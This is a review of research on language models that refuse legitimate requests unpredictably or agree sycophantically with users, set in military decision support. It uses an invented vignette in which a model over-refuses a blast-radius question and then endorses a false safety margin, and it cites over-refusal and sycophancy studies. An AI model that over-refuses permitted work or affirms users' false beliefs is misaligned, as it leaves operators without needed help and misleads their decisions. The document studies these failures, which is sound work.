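# Unpredictable refusals and over-compliance by AI models in high-stakes decision support

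## What refusals and over-compliance are, and why operators care

People who have to decide quickly often use a decision aid, which is any system that informs or advises them, such as a cockpit alarm or a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions. The operator is the person who uses the aid and acts on its output. A language model can fail an operator by refusing a legitimate request without warning, or by going along with a request or belief it should have challenged.

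An invented case shows both refusal and over-compliance. A staff officer has two minutes to say whether a strike can go ahead near friendly troops. The officer asks a model for the weapon's blast radius, and the model replies that it cannot help with questions about weapons. The officer rewords the question, asking how far from the point of impact the troops should stand, and gets a figure at once. The officer then remarks that this figure must already include a safety margin, so the troops can stay where they are. The model agrees, although the figure includes no margin. The officer knows that the refusal took up time, but does not notice that the model has agreed to something false.

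### Kinds of non-answer

A refusal is a model's statement that it will not answer for safety or policy reasons. It is an over-refusal if the request was legitimate for this user in this setting, as the officer's was. A deflection neither refuses nor answers. For example, a model asked for a blast radius might explain that explosive effects depend on many factors, or change the subject. Some services also run a separate filter alongside the model, and the operator may get a blank response when the filter is triggered. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks knowledge or confidence. A loss of service, such as a dropped connection or a request that times out, can also leave the operator without an answer.

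In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to soldiers' questions in nearly the same way. They presumed that filters caused the blank replies, and counted these separately because a filter is much easier to change or remove than a behavior trained into the model.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes looser distinctions, using "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the model doesn't know or won't say. In the formal version, a system designer defines three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply fit human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains completely. This scheme is sensible for a designer, but it also shows the operator's difficulty, since three quite different causes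 produce the same output.

The officer's next step depends on the cause. If the model abstained, the officer may be able to supply the missing fact. If it refused, more facts about the target may not help, but rewording the request might. Resending the same request is worthwhile after a timeout, but probably not after a filter has blocked it.

The wording of a reply often doesn't show why a model failed to answer. In an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, some participants saw only the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question." The researchers used it to represent a lack of knowledge, but a model refusing on policy grounds could produce the same words. The opening of a reply also doesn't settle whether the model complied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, first codes whether a model complied fully,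 partly or not at all, because what a model claims to be doing often differs from what it does. The taxonomy then separates policy-based reasons, which point to an outside constraint, from ethics-based reasons, which present the request itself as unacceptable.

Even researchers with time and software find it hard to sort these replies. FitzGerald and colleagues adjusted their approach tens of times before settling on a two-stage method. Their program searched each reply for phrases such as "i can't", and a second model then classified the replies that contained one. When they tried the second model alone, it marked many complete answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the subject matter had triggered its own safety training. One of their machine-written test questions is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, but it doesn't name a carrier. A model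 could decline that question because it lacks information or because of a policy, and an operator with two minutes would struggle to tell which.

### Over-compliance and its two forms

Over-compliance is when a model goes along with a request or premise that it should have challenged or declined. The model may agree with a false belief, as it did about the safety margin. It may also carry out an instruction that it should have questioned. This would have happened if the officer had asked for a draft order leaving the troops in place and the model had written it without comment.

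Sycophancy is over-compliance in which the model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Researchers have measured it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's conduct in personal conflicts, support for existing political views and failure to question how a user frames a situation. Not all agreement is sycophancy, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, and they also treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error. Their standard is more useful for operational work because staff officers are presumably right about most of what they tell a model, and a model that disputed every assumption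 would be no help to an officer who has two minutes.

Over-compliance can be harder to spot than a refusal, because each step may look reasonable. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes AI coding agents that keep modifying software when no change is warranted. Existing tests of such agents mostly reward resolving an issue and give no credit for leaving sound code alone. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) also studies over-compliance, using a benchmark that measures how far one user instruction can move a model from the action it would otherwise have preferred.

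### How training produces both habits

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then gives it example requests with good responses to imitate. Preference training adjusts it towards responses that people, or a model used in their place, rate more highly.

Models learn to refuse largely from examples. Developers train them on harmful requests paired with safe refusals, and the models learn to refuse similar requests, which can include harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports fine-tuning three models this way. Afterward, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest more than 75%, but rejection of prompts that only looked toxic rose above 20%. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about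 10% during the early and middle phases of training. Wen and colleagues cite work in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without loss of general ability, while an excessive number made models overly defensive.

Two further studies suggest that models learn to associate particular harmless wording with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the openly harmful words from harmful training requests and defines the harmless wording that remains as "refusal triggers". Benign questions that models wrongly rejected were closer to these triggers in the models' internal representations than those they accepted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests the idea by intervention. It used five training sets built from the same 256 harmful queries, and in each set only the responses to queries containing one chosen word ("drug",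 "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") included a refusal statement. Each resulting model became less likely to answer harmless questions containing its chosen word, while its handling of other questions stayed largely the same. A mechanism like this would explain why the officer's rewording worked, since it removed the word "blast" without changing the need behind the question.

The origin of sycophancy is less settled. The usual explanation is preference training, a common form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On this account, people prefer answers that agree with them and rate those answers higher, so the model learns to agree. Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. Matching the user's views was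 among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness also raised a response's chances. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the evidence up to that point mostly observational.

Later measurements weakened this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one large collection of ratings, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in the second collection still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in the third slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Ratings can therefore reward flattery, but this depends heavily on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge.

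Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested saved copies of three open models after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic after fine-tuning as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two behaviours had separate origins. Every model deferred to claims in the question straight after pre-training, and a claim from a professor already carried more weight than one from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that point, but appeared in every model after further training.

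These two studies partly conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models straight from pre-training gave up correct answers under pushback even more often than the fine-tuned versions did. But they used a series of four escalating rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues' finding rests on a bare objection to a multiple-choice answer, and that may explain much of the difference. Either way, preference ratings seem to be one of several causes. The officer's remark about the safety margin was a claim inside a message, and Yao and colleagues trace deference to that kind of claim to pre-training. They also found that when an objection names an alternative answer, most fully trained models abandon firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, so an operator can't take a changed answer as a sign that the model was unsure.

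### Reliability and predictability

Suppose two decision aids each fail on one question in ten. One fails on every question about weapon effects, which make up a tenth of the questions, and never on anything else. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such systems. One of the paper's measures can distinguish them by taking the success rate p on each question over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results. The aid with the known gap scores 1, because every p is either 0 or 1. The random one scores 0.8², or 0.64, because every p is 0.9.

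That measure captures consistency, which is not quite what an operator needs, because an aid that always failed on the same scattered questions, with no pattern a person could learn, would also score 1. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability and measure it by whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success. For an operator, it is clearer to define reliability as how often the aid fails and predictability as how well the operator can tell in advance when it will help and when it will fail.

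People can work around an AI's failures if they understand when they occur. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study of AI players in a simulated battle. The researchers had set each AI to stop attacking under particular conditions, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked out the rule made better choices about when to switch the AI on, and could also use their own units to lure enemies out of the quadrant to prevent the failure. The researchers conclude that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team than a more capable but complicated one.

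*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes such understanding as a mental model, the user's sense of which kinds of input the AI will or won't get right. Users build this mental model slowly, through experience, and an update to the AI can suddenly make it wrong. Over-compliance is hard to learn to predict because the operator's own mistake often triggers it. The officer could learn that the AI refuses requests containing the word "blast", but could not know which of the stated assumptions was false.

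### Trust and what operators do with it

*Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude, it doesn't always determine behaviour. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to use it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is on the task at hand, so an officer might rightly trust a model on map distances and distrust it on munitions.

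Research on alarms distinguishes operator compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm or gives advice, from operator reliance, which is assuming that all is well while the aid is silent. A pilot who no longer believes a warning may ignore it when it sounds but still assume that all is well when it is silent.

Automation bias is following an aid's output instead of doing one's own checks. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes this as happening even when contradictory evidence is available. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is the opposite error, ignoring or switching off an aid that would have helped. Lee and See also describe some paper mill operators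 who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the job done when a system blocks or slows it. The officer's rewording was a small example, and others include using a backup mode, silencing an alarm or switching to another tool.

### Refusals that are right

Some refusals are correct. A model should decline to help plan an unlawful attack, and abstaining is better than guessing a safe distance. But a question about blast radius reads much the same whether it comes from a staff officer protecting troops or someone planning a bombing, and the model may have little besides the text to go on. FitzGerald and colleagues hold that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate query, which leaves open how the model can tell that a query is legitimate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which cautious policies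 reduce risk but make a system less usable, while permissive ones increase exposure to harm.

Operators therefore need a model to refuse the right requests, and they need to foresee its refusals early enough to have another source ready. A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee either, and a model with a high rate isn't necessarily faulty.

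## Theory: how unpredictable help changes what an operator should do

Engineering psychologists developed the main theories of how people use decision aids before language models existed. The theories were designed for autopilots, process controllers and warning lights, which either work or fail, and either give a signal or don't. They need some adjustment to apply to refusals, where an aid could answer a question but declines to.

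### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the problems of automation by what people do with it. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Automation bias is one form of misuse. Disuse commonly follows false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result, and this can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

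On this account, over-refusals by language models will lead to disuse, and sycophancy will lead to misuse. The account also shifts some of the blame away from the operator. If a headquarters gave its staff officers a chatbot whose developer had tuned its refusals for the general public, that decision would arguably be abuse, and the officers' disuse of the chatbot would follow from it.

It is unclear from the account how often an aid must refuse before ignoring it becomes sensible. An aid that refuses often enough may not help at all, in which case ignoring it is not disuse. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats both misuse and disuse as errors of choice. For example, operators may not notice that they can choose between automated and manual work, or may misjudge the value of each. In a simple case, an operator can calculate those values.

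### What a refusal costs under a deadline

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator working alone gets 75% of decisions right, and with an answer from the aid gets 92% right. If the aid refuses, the operator has lost time, has to rush, and gets only 65% right. When the aid refuses a share r of requests, the accuracy from consulting it is

0.92(1 − r) + 0.65r = 0.92 − 0.27r.

Consulting is worthwhile as long as this is above 0.75, which holds when r is below 0.17/0.27, or about 0.63. So the operator should keep consulting an aid that refuses half of all requests, and giving up after a handful of refusals would be disuse.

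That tolerance depends on how accurately the operator decides after a refusal. Suppose rushed decisions are right only 30% of the time, perhaps because many late ones count as wrong. Overall accuracy is then 0.92 − 0.62r, and consulting the model stops improving accuracy at a refusal rate of about 0.27. Two operators could see the same refusals from the same model and rightly make opposite choices about using it, because one has more time to recover.

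If the operator can foresee a refusal, they skip the aid for that question and work at their normal pace. Accuracy is then 0.92 − 0.17r, which stays above 0.75 unless the aid refuses everything. At a refusal rate of 20%, the operator is right 88.6% of the time if refusals are foreseeable. If they are unforeseeable, this falls to 86.6% when rushed accuracy is 65%, and to 79.6% when it is 30%. A test that reported only the refusal rate would not distinguish these three cases.

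The same arithmetic applies to rewording a refused request. Suppose the operator can either stop and decide in a rush, with 65% accuracy, or try once more. If the new wording works, accuracy returns to 92%. If it fails, the lost time cuts accuracy to 30%. Trying again is the better choice only if it works more than about 56% of the time. An operator who has learned that the word "blast" triggers refusals may succeed much more often than that, but one who is guessing at the cause may not.

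All these losses depend on a fixed deadline. An operator with time to spare can recover from a refusal at a normal pace, so consulting the model causes only some delay. Operators can also protect themselves by starting their own estimate while they wait for the model's reply, although this takes attention. A deflection could waste more time than a plain refusal, because the operator has to read it to discover that it contains no answer.

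### Refusals that cluster

The example also assumes that refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions are hard and the aid refuses exactly those. Alone, the operator gets 80% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right. With the aid's answers, these figures rise to 95% and 80%. Rushing lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on either kind. The overall averages are the same as before, but consulting the aid now yields 85% accuracy, compared with 86.6% when the same number of refusals fall at random. Accuracy is lower because the aid refuses the questions on which its answers would help most.

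But clustering also makes refusals easier to learn to predict. An operator who notices the pattern and stops asking the hard questions gets 87% right, slightly more than with random refusals. Whether clustering does harm therefore depends on whether the operator can recognise the kind of question the model refuses before asking it.

There is some evidence that refusals do cluster. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, along with paraphrases of each. A model usually either complied with nearly every version of a request or refused nearly every version. The models almost never refused requests that the study had labelled borderline, but they refused those labelled "likely harmful" 57% of the time. An operator's questions about munitions might well fall near the "likely harmful" group.

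The study mainly tested whether models could predict their own refusals, which matters here because an advance warning would let the operator skip the aid. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received that request in a new conversation. Three of the four models were right at least 89% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B was right 80% of the time. On requests that a model refused only sometimes, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Both Claude models predicted less accurately on weapons than on hate speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions covered 85% of cases and were 98% accurate, so a usable warning seems possible for some models, but Llama's most confident predictions were only 76% accurate.

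Knowing a prompt's topic may not be enough to predict a refusal if small changes in wording also matter. An operator planning ahead needs to know both how often a model refuses and whether a harmless rewording would reverse the result. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) argues that tests of over-refusal mostly judge each prompt separately, so they measure only the first.

### What trust rests on

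The calculations so far assume that operators know how the aid behaves. In practice, they have to form an impression from experience. Lee and See argue that operators' trust rests on three kinds of information: the aid's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They also argue that trust is more stable when it rests on several of these than when it rests on one.

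A refusal can damage an operator's trust in an aid's performance, process and purpose. To the operator, it is a performance failure, and if they can't tell what caused it, the aid's process also becomes harder to understand. A refusal that presents the request itself as unacceptable may damage trust in the aid's purpose too, since a staff officer could reasonably conclude that the developer did not build it for soldiers. If so, a refusal that cites an outside rule should harm trust less than one that makes a moral objection, even though both leave the officer without an answer.

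Sycophancy, by contrast, should raise trust, because agreement looks like good performance and may also suggest that the aid shares the operator's goals. Lee and See's theory explains this rise, but it assumes that operators can observe how well an aid performs. That assumption fails when a model confirms a mistaken belief, because the operator sees the error as a success.

Calibration is one way trust can match an aid's abilities. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts particular functions separately instead of judging the system as a whole. For example, an officer might trust a model on map distances but not on munitions. This is a good defence against refusals that stay within one subject, but it doesn't help with scattered refusals, because there is no function to single out. Sycophancy is even harder to handle this way, because it depends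 on the operator's mistakes rather than the subject.

This fits a result that Lee and See cite from earlier experiments with industrial controllers, in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one. They also note that people will rely on automation with a fault they already know about. If the same holds for refusals, a model with a broad but clearly stated restriction could keep more of its users' trust than one that refuses less often but for no visible reason.

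Trust also affects what operators learn. An operator who distrusts an aid uses it less, sees less of what it can do, and has little reason to change their mind. Lee and See point out that this is worse for some kinds of automation than others. A person can watch a display that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but can't observe how an automatic controller runs a pump without handing over the pump. A language model is like the controller, because it shows nothing until somebody asks it a question. If a developer corrected its over-refusals, officers who had stopped asking would not find out.

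By contrast, operators check a trusted aid less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the aid occasionally fails. Sycophancy fits this pattern well because only a check would reveal its failures.

### Refusals as warnings

The distinction between operator compliance (acting on a warning) and operator reliance (assuming all is well without one) comes from Joachim Meyer's work on alarms. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students monitor a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator. They only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to ones that carried no information. The results suggested that operator compliance and operator reliance were separate dimensions of trust. Meyer later made the distinction part of a general analysis of warnings in *Conceptual issues in the study of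 dynamic hazard warnings*. The usual prediction is that false alarms weaken operator compliance, while missed hazards weaken operator reliance.

Refusals don't fit the usual categories of false alarm and miss. A cockpit alarm indicates a problem with the aircraft, and a pilot who dismisses a false one still has all the information they had before. A refusal contains no information about the battlefield, so an operator who asked for a blast radius and dismisses the refusal still needs the figure. They have to find it elsewhere or get the model to provide it. Discounting refusals should therefore lead to workarounds, whereas discounting an alarm would lead to inaction.

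Meyer's distinction fits better if a refusal counts as a warning about the request. An over-refusal is then a false alarm, and operator compliance means dropping a refused request. After enough over-refusals, an officer might automatically reword every refused request, including the rare one that the model was right to refuse. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) describes false alarms in car collision warnings as random activations that match no threat. Over-refusals triggered by a word such as "blast" are not random in that way, so the officer can learn from the pattern but can also see exactly what to rephrase.

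Operator reliance, on this reading, means taking an ordinary answer as a sign that nothing was wrong with the question. When a model accepts a false premise, it has missed something it should have flagged. In theory, such misses should reduce reliance, but only if the operator discovers them. Frequent refusals might even increase unwarranted reliance, because an officer who has seen a model object to harmless questions could easily assume that it would have objected to a mistaken one.

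### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests and the model should refuse 50 of them. It refuses 95% of those 50 and 5% of the other 9,950. About 498 of its roughly 545 refusals, or 91%, are therefore wrong. Operators who learn to discount its refusals are responding sensibly to their experience, even though the model classifies 95% of both kinds of request correctly.

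The cause is the low base rate, the small share of requests that are improper. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were improper, the same model would refuse 1,400 requests, and only 32% of those refusals would be wrong. A developer could therefore test a model on a set with many harmful requests and find that most of its refusals are justified, even though most of the refusals staff receive after delivery would be wrong.

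Alarm designers face a similar problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most times it sounds, because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Riley likewise attribute much disuse to designers who ignore the base rate when they set an alarm's threshold. But a driver can often see that there is no obstacle, whereas an operator may not know whether a refusal was wrong, particularly if the model gives no reason.

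### Thresholds and discrimination

There are two quite different ways to lower the refusal rate. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes them. It treats the model as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused any request that scored above a threshold. Legitimate requests tend to score low and improper ones high, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap, so any threshold will produce errors.

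Let H be the share of improper requests that the model refuses and F the share of legitimate ones it refuses. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means a greater willingness to refuse. The invented headquarters model has H = 0.95 and F = 0.05, so its d′ is about 3.29 and its c is 0. Its developer could raise the threshold until it refused only 1% of legitimate requests, or could improve the model until d′ was 4 while leaving c at 0. The effects on the same 10,000 requests would be:

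| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Improper requests answered | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (d′ = 3.29) | 498 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Higher threshold (d′ = 3.29) | 100 | 8.4 | 71% |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 4) | 226 | 1.1 | 82% |

Raising the threshold avoids about 400 over-refusals but adds about six improper answers. That is worthwhile only if one improper answer does less harm than about 68 over-refusals. The headquarters and the developer might well disagree on whether it does, since over-refusals hurt the operators, while the developer may get much of the blame for a harmful answer. Better discrimination reduces both errors, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. But even the improved model's refusals are mostly wrong, because improper requests are still just as rare.

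Changing a model's threshold appears to be easier than improving its discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. All 13 had a lower threshold for refusing under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit instructions, including a default for uncertain cases, lowered the average threshold (c) from 0.51 to 0.36 but left discrimination (d′) nearly unchanged, at 2.36 and 2.41. Those averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under the vague instructions, and about 80% and 5.8% under the most explicit.

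A commander who tells a model to be more helpful to soldiers should therefore expect fewer refusals of both kinds, but can't count on the model getting better at choosing which requests to refuse. This evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their prompts also contained no facts about a particular user or mission, and such facts might help a model choose better.

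### When agreement stops being evidence

Signal detection theory deals with whether a model should answer, while sycophancy affects how confident an answer should make the operator. A third invented example shows by how much. An operator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, and an independent aid is right 92% of the time. They agree on the correct answer in 0.75 × 0.92 = 69% of cases and on the wrong one in 0.25 × 0.08 = 2%. When they agree, the operator should be 69/71, or about 97%, confident.

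Now suppose that the aid repeats the operator's view half the time and otherwise judges independently. The two then agree on the correct answer in 72% of cases and on the wrong one in 13.5%, so agreement justifies only 84% confidence. An operator who doesn't know that the aid sometimes repeats their view will still be 97% confident.

Both versions of the aid are right 79% of the time when they contradict the operator, because in this example sycophancy never causes a contradiction. But the sycophantic aid contradicts the operator half as often. Over 100 questions, it would correct 11 or 12 of the operator's 25 mistakes, while the independent aid would correct 23. An operator who always followed the sycophantic aid would be right 83.5% of the time, which is still better than working alone. The harm comes from the operator's misplaced confidence, which might lead them to skip a further check.

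*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen to a perfectly rational user. The user forms a hypothesis, shares it with a chatbot and receives an example that bears on it. An unbiased chatbot draws examples from the actual world, and over time these lead the user towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples from what would be expected if the hypothesis were correct. If the user treats these as independent evidence, they become steadily more confident in their original hypothesis. Averaged over all possible starting hypotheses, users' beliefs move no closer to the truth.

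If the officer asked for past cases in which troops had been safe at a certain distance, a model could mislead them even if every case it listed was genuine. Batista and Griffiths also tested their account on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind a set of numbers. Of those using an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses.

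One defence is to ask the model before revealing a view. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, separates deference to the user from deference to opinions in general. It compares the probabilities a model gives when the prompt contains no opinion, an unnamed person's opinion or the user's own. Both kinds of deference make the model's agreement less informative to an operator, and only the answer given without any opinion in the prompt comes close to independent evidence. The officer would have done better to ask what margin the figure included than to remark that it must include one.

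Even a model that hasn't heard the operator's opinion may make the same errors, for instance because both rely on the same faulty report. Suppose the model is right 92% of the time overall, but is wrong in 20% of the cases where the operator is wrong, instead of the 8% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between them then justifies about 94% confidence, not 97%.

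## Laboratory experiments with imperfect automation

In a typical laboratory study of automation, a volunteer does two or three tasks at once on a computer, and an alarm or adviser helps with one of them. The experimenter decides when the aid fails and gives different volunteers aids with different faults. This control lets researchers test predictions that would be hard to settle from accident records, including Meyer's prediction that false alarms weaken operators' compliance while misses weaken their reliance.

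### False alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The student had to press a key if the gauge left a safe range, which changed on every trial. The gauge went out of range on half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

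One group worked without an aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on 60% of trials but erred in opposite directions. The first alert sounded on all 40 trials with a failure, but also on 32 of the 40 without one. The second never gave a false alarm but sounded on only 8 of the 40 trials with a failure. In signal detection terms, the two aids had the same weak discrimination (a d′ of about 1.4) and opposite thresholds. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid was imperfect and which way it would err.

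| Group | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | Response time, all trials | Response time after a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as Meyer's distinction predicts. They responded to its rare alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did. They also knew that the absence of an alert meant little, and took it to mean that nothing was wrong on only 5% of the failures the aid missed.

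False alarms hurt performance more. Engineering psychologists speak of the "cry wolf" effect when people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to the next alert or ignore it. These students still reported 93% of the failures that the aid correctly flagged, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Overall, they were slower and less accurate than students with no aid.

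The false alarms also weakened operator reliance, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students controlled the ball in the seconds before any failure or alert. The average error was 243 for the false-alarm group, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and 131 or less for the other two. The gap between the two faulty aids could be chance, but the students with false alarms did clearly worse than those with the perfect aid. They seem to have been watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

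Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had already tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones with similar alerts. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in those flights drew attention to the system gauges and away from other tasks, but the data were too limited for a firm conclusion. The later experiment included many more errors, but each group had only eight students, and the miss-prone group had seven after the researchers dropped one. Some other experiments have found that misses also lower operator compliance a little, so the asymmetry may be less clear-cut than this experiment suggests.

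One of the explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are obvious and often annoying, while misses may go unnoticed. People may therefore form a general impression that the aid is bad, instead of noticing that it errs in only one direction. Over-refusals are just as obvious, and if officers generalise in the same way, pointless refusals would also make them double-check the model's ordinary answers. That runs against the possibility, raised by the theory, that a model which often objects will seem more trustworthy when it doesn't.

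Over-compliance is closer to a miss by the aid. But after every trial, the students' screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right, so they learned of each missed failure within 30 seconds. An officer gets no such signal when a model agrees with a mistaken safety margin, so the students' success in catching the aid's misses is probably close to the best anyone could hope for.

### How reliable an aid has to be

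Researchers often quote a reliability of about 70% as the point below which people would do better with no aid. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold nearer 75% and warn that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, objects that the 70% figure combines results from a wide variety of studies, and calls for further work before anyone applies it to soldiers looking for targets.

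The results from Dixon and colleagues support that caution. A single reliability percentage doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes, and in their experiment the kind of error mattered a good deal. Both faulty aids were 60% reliable, but only one clearly made students worse at monitoring the gauge than students who had no aid. The miss-prone group's accuracy and speed on that task did not differ reliably from the unaided group's, although with so few students the experiment could have missed a real loss.

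The 70% figure also leaves out how well people perform without help. The unaided students' d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 94% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer, so they were far better at the task than the aids were. An aid that is right 60% of the time can do little for such people except prompt them to look. But people who answer a question correctly 55% of the time would do better by simply following an aid that is right 65% of the time. The figure is best treated as a rough average over the tasks experimenters happened to choose.

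The figure comes from experiments on aids that gave wrong signals, so it doesn't show that a model becomes useless once it refuses more than 30% of requests. A refusal gives the operator no wrong answer to follow, and in the theory section's first example, an aid that refused half of all requests was still worth consulting.

### Steady and varying reliability

An inconsistent aid may not simply be a worse one, despite the evidence so far. The main support for this comes from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults flew a simple computer simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel supply by hand, while automation monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault.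 When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had up to ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had the same average reliability, about 72%. All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

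The groups performed about equally in the first block, but from the second block on, people with the varying automation caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the group with steady automation stayed low. The varying group's reactions were no slower, and its tracking and fuel management were no worse. Surprisingly, whether the steady automation caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference.

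The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that repetition hardens this attitude. Automation that performs consistently gives people no reason to revise it. The result is usually called complacency, which means failing to keep watch because of an unjustified assumption that all is well.

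For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off without changing the green light. People in the steady group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those in the varying group. So variation left people better prepared for a complete failure, as well as more alert to occasional lapses.

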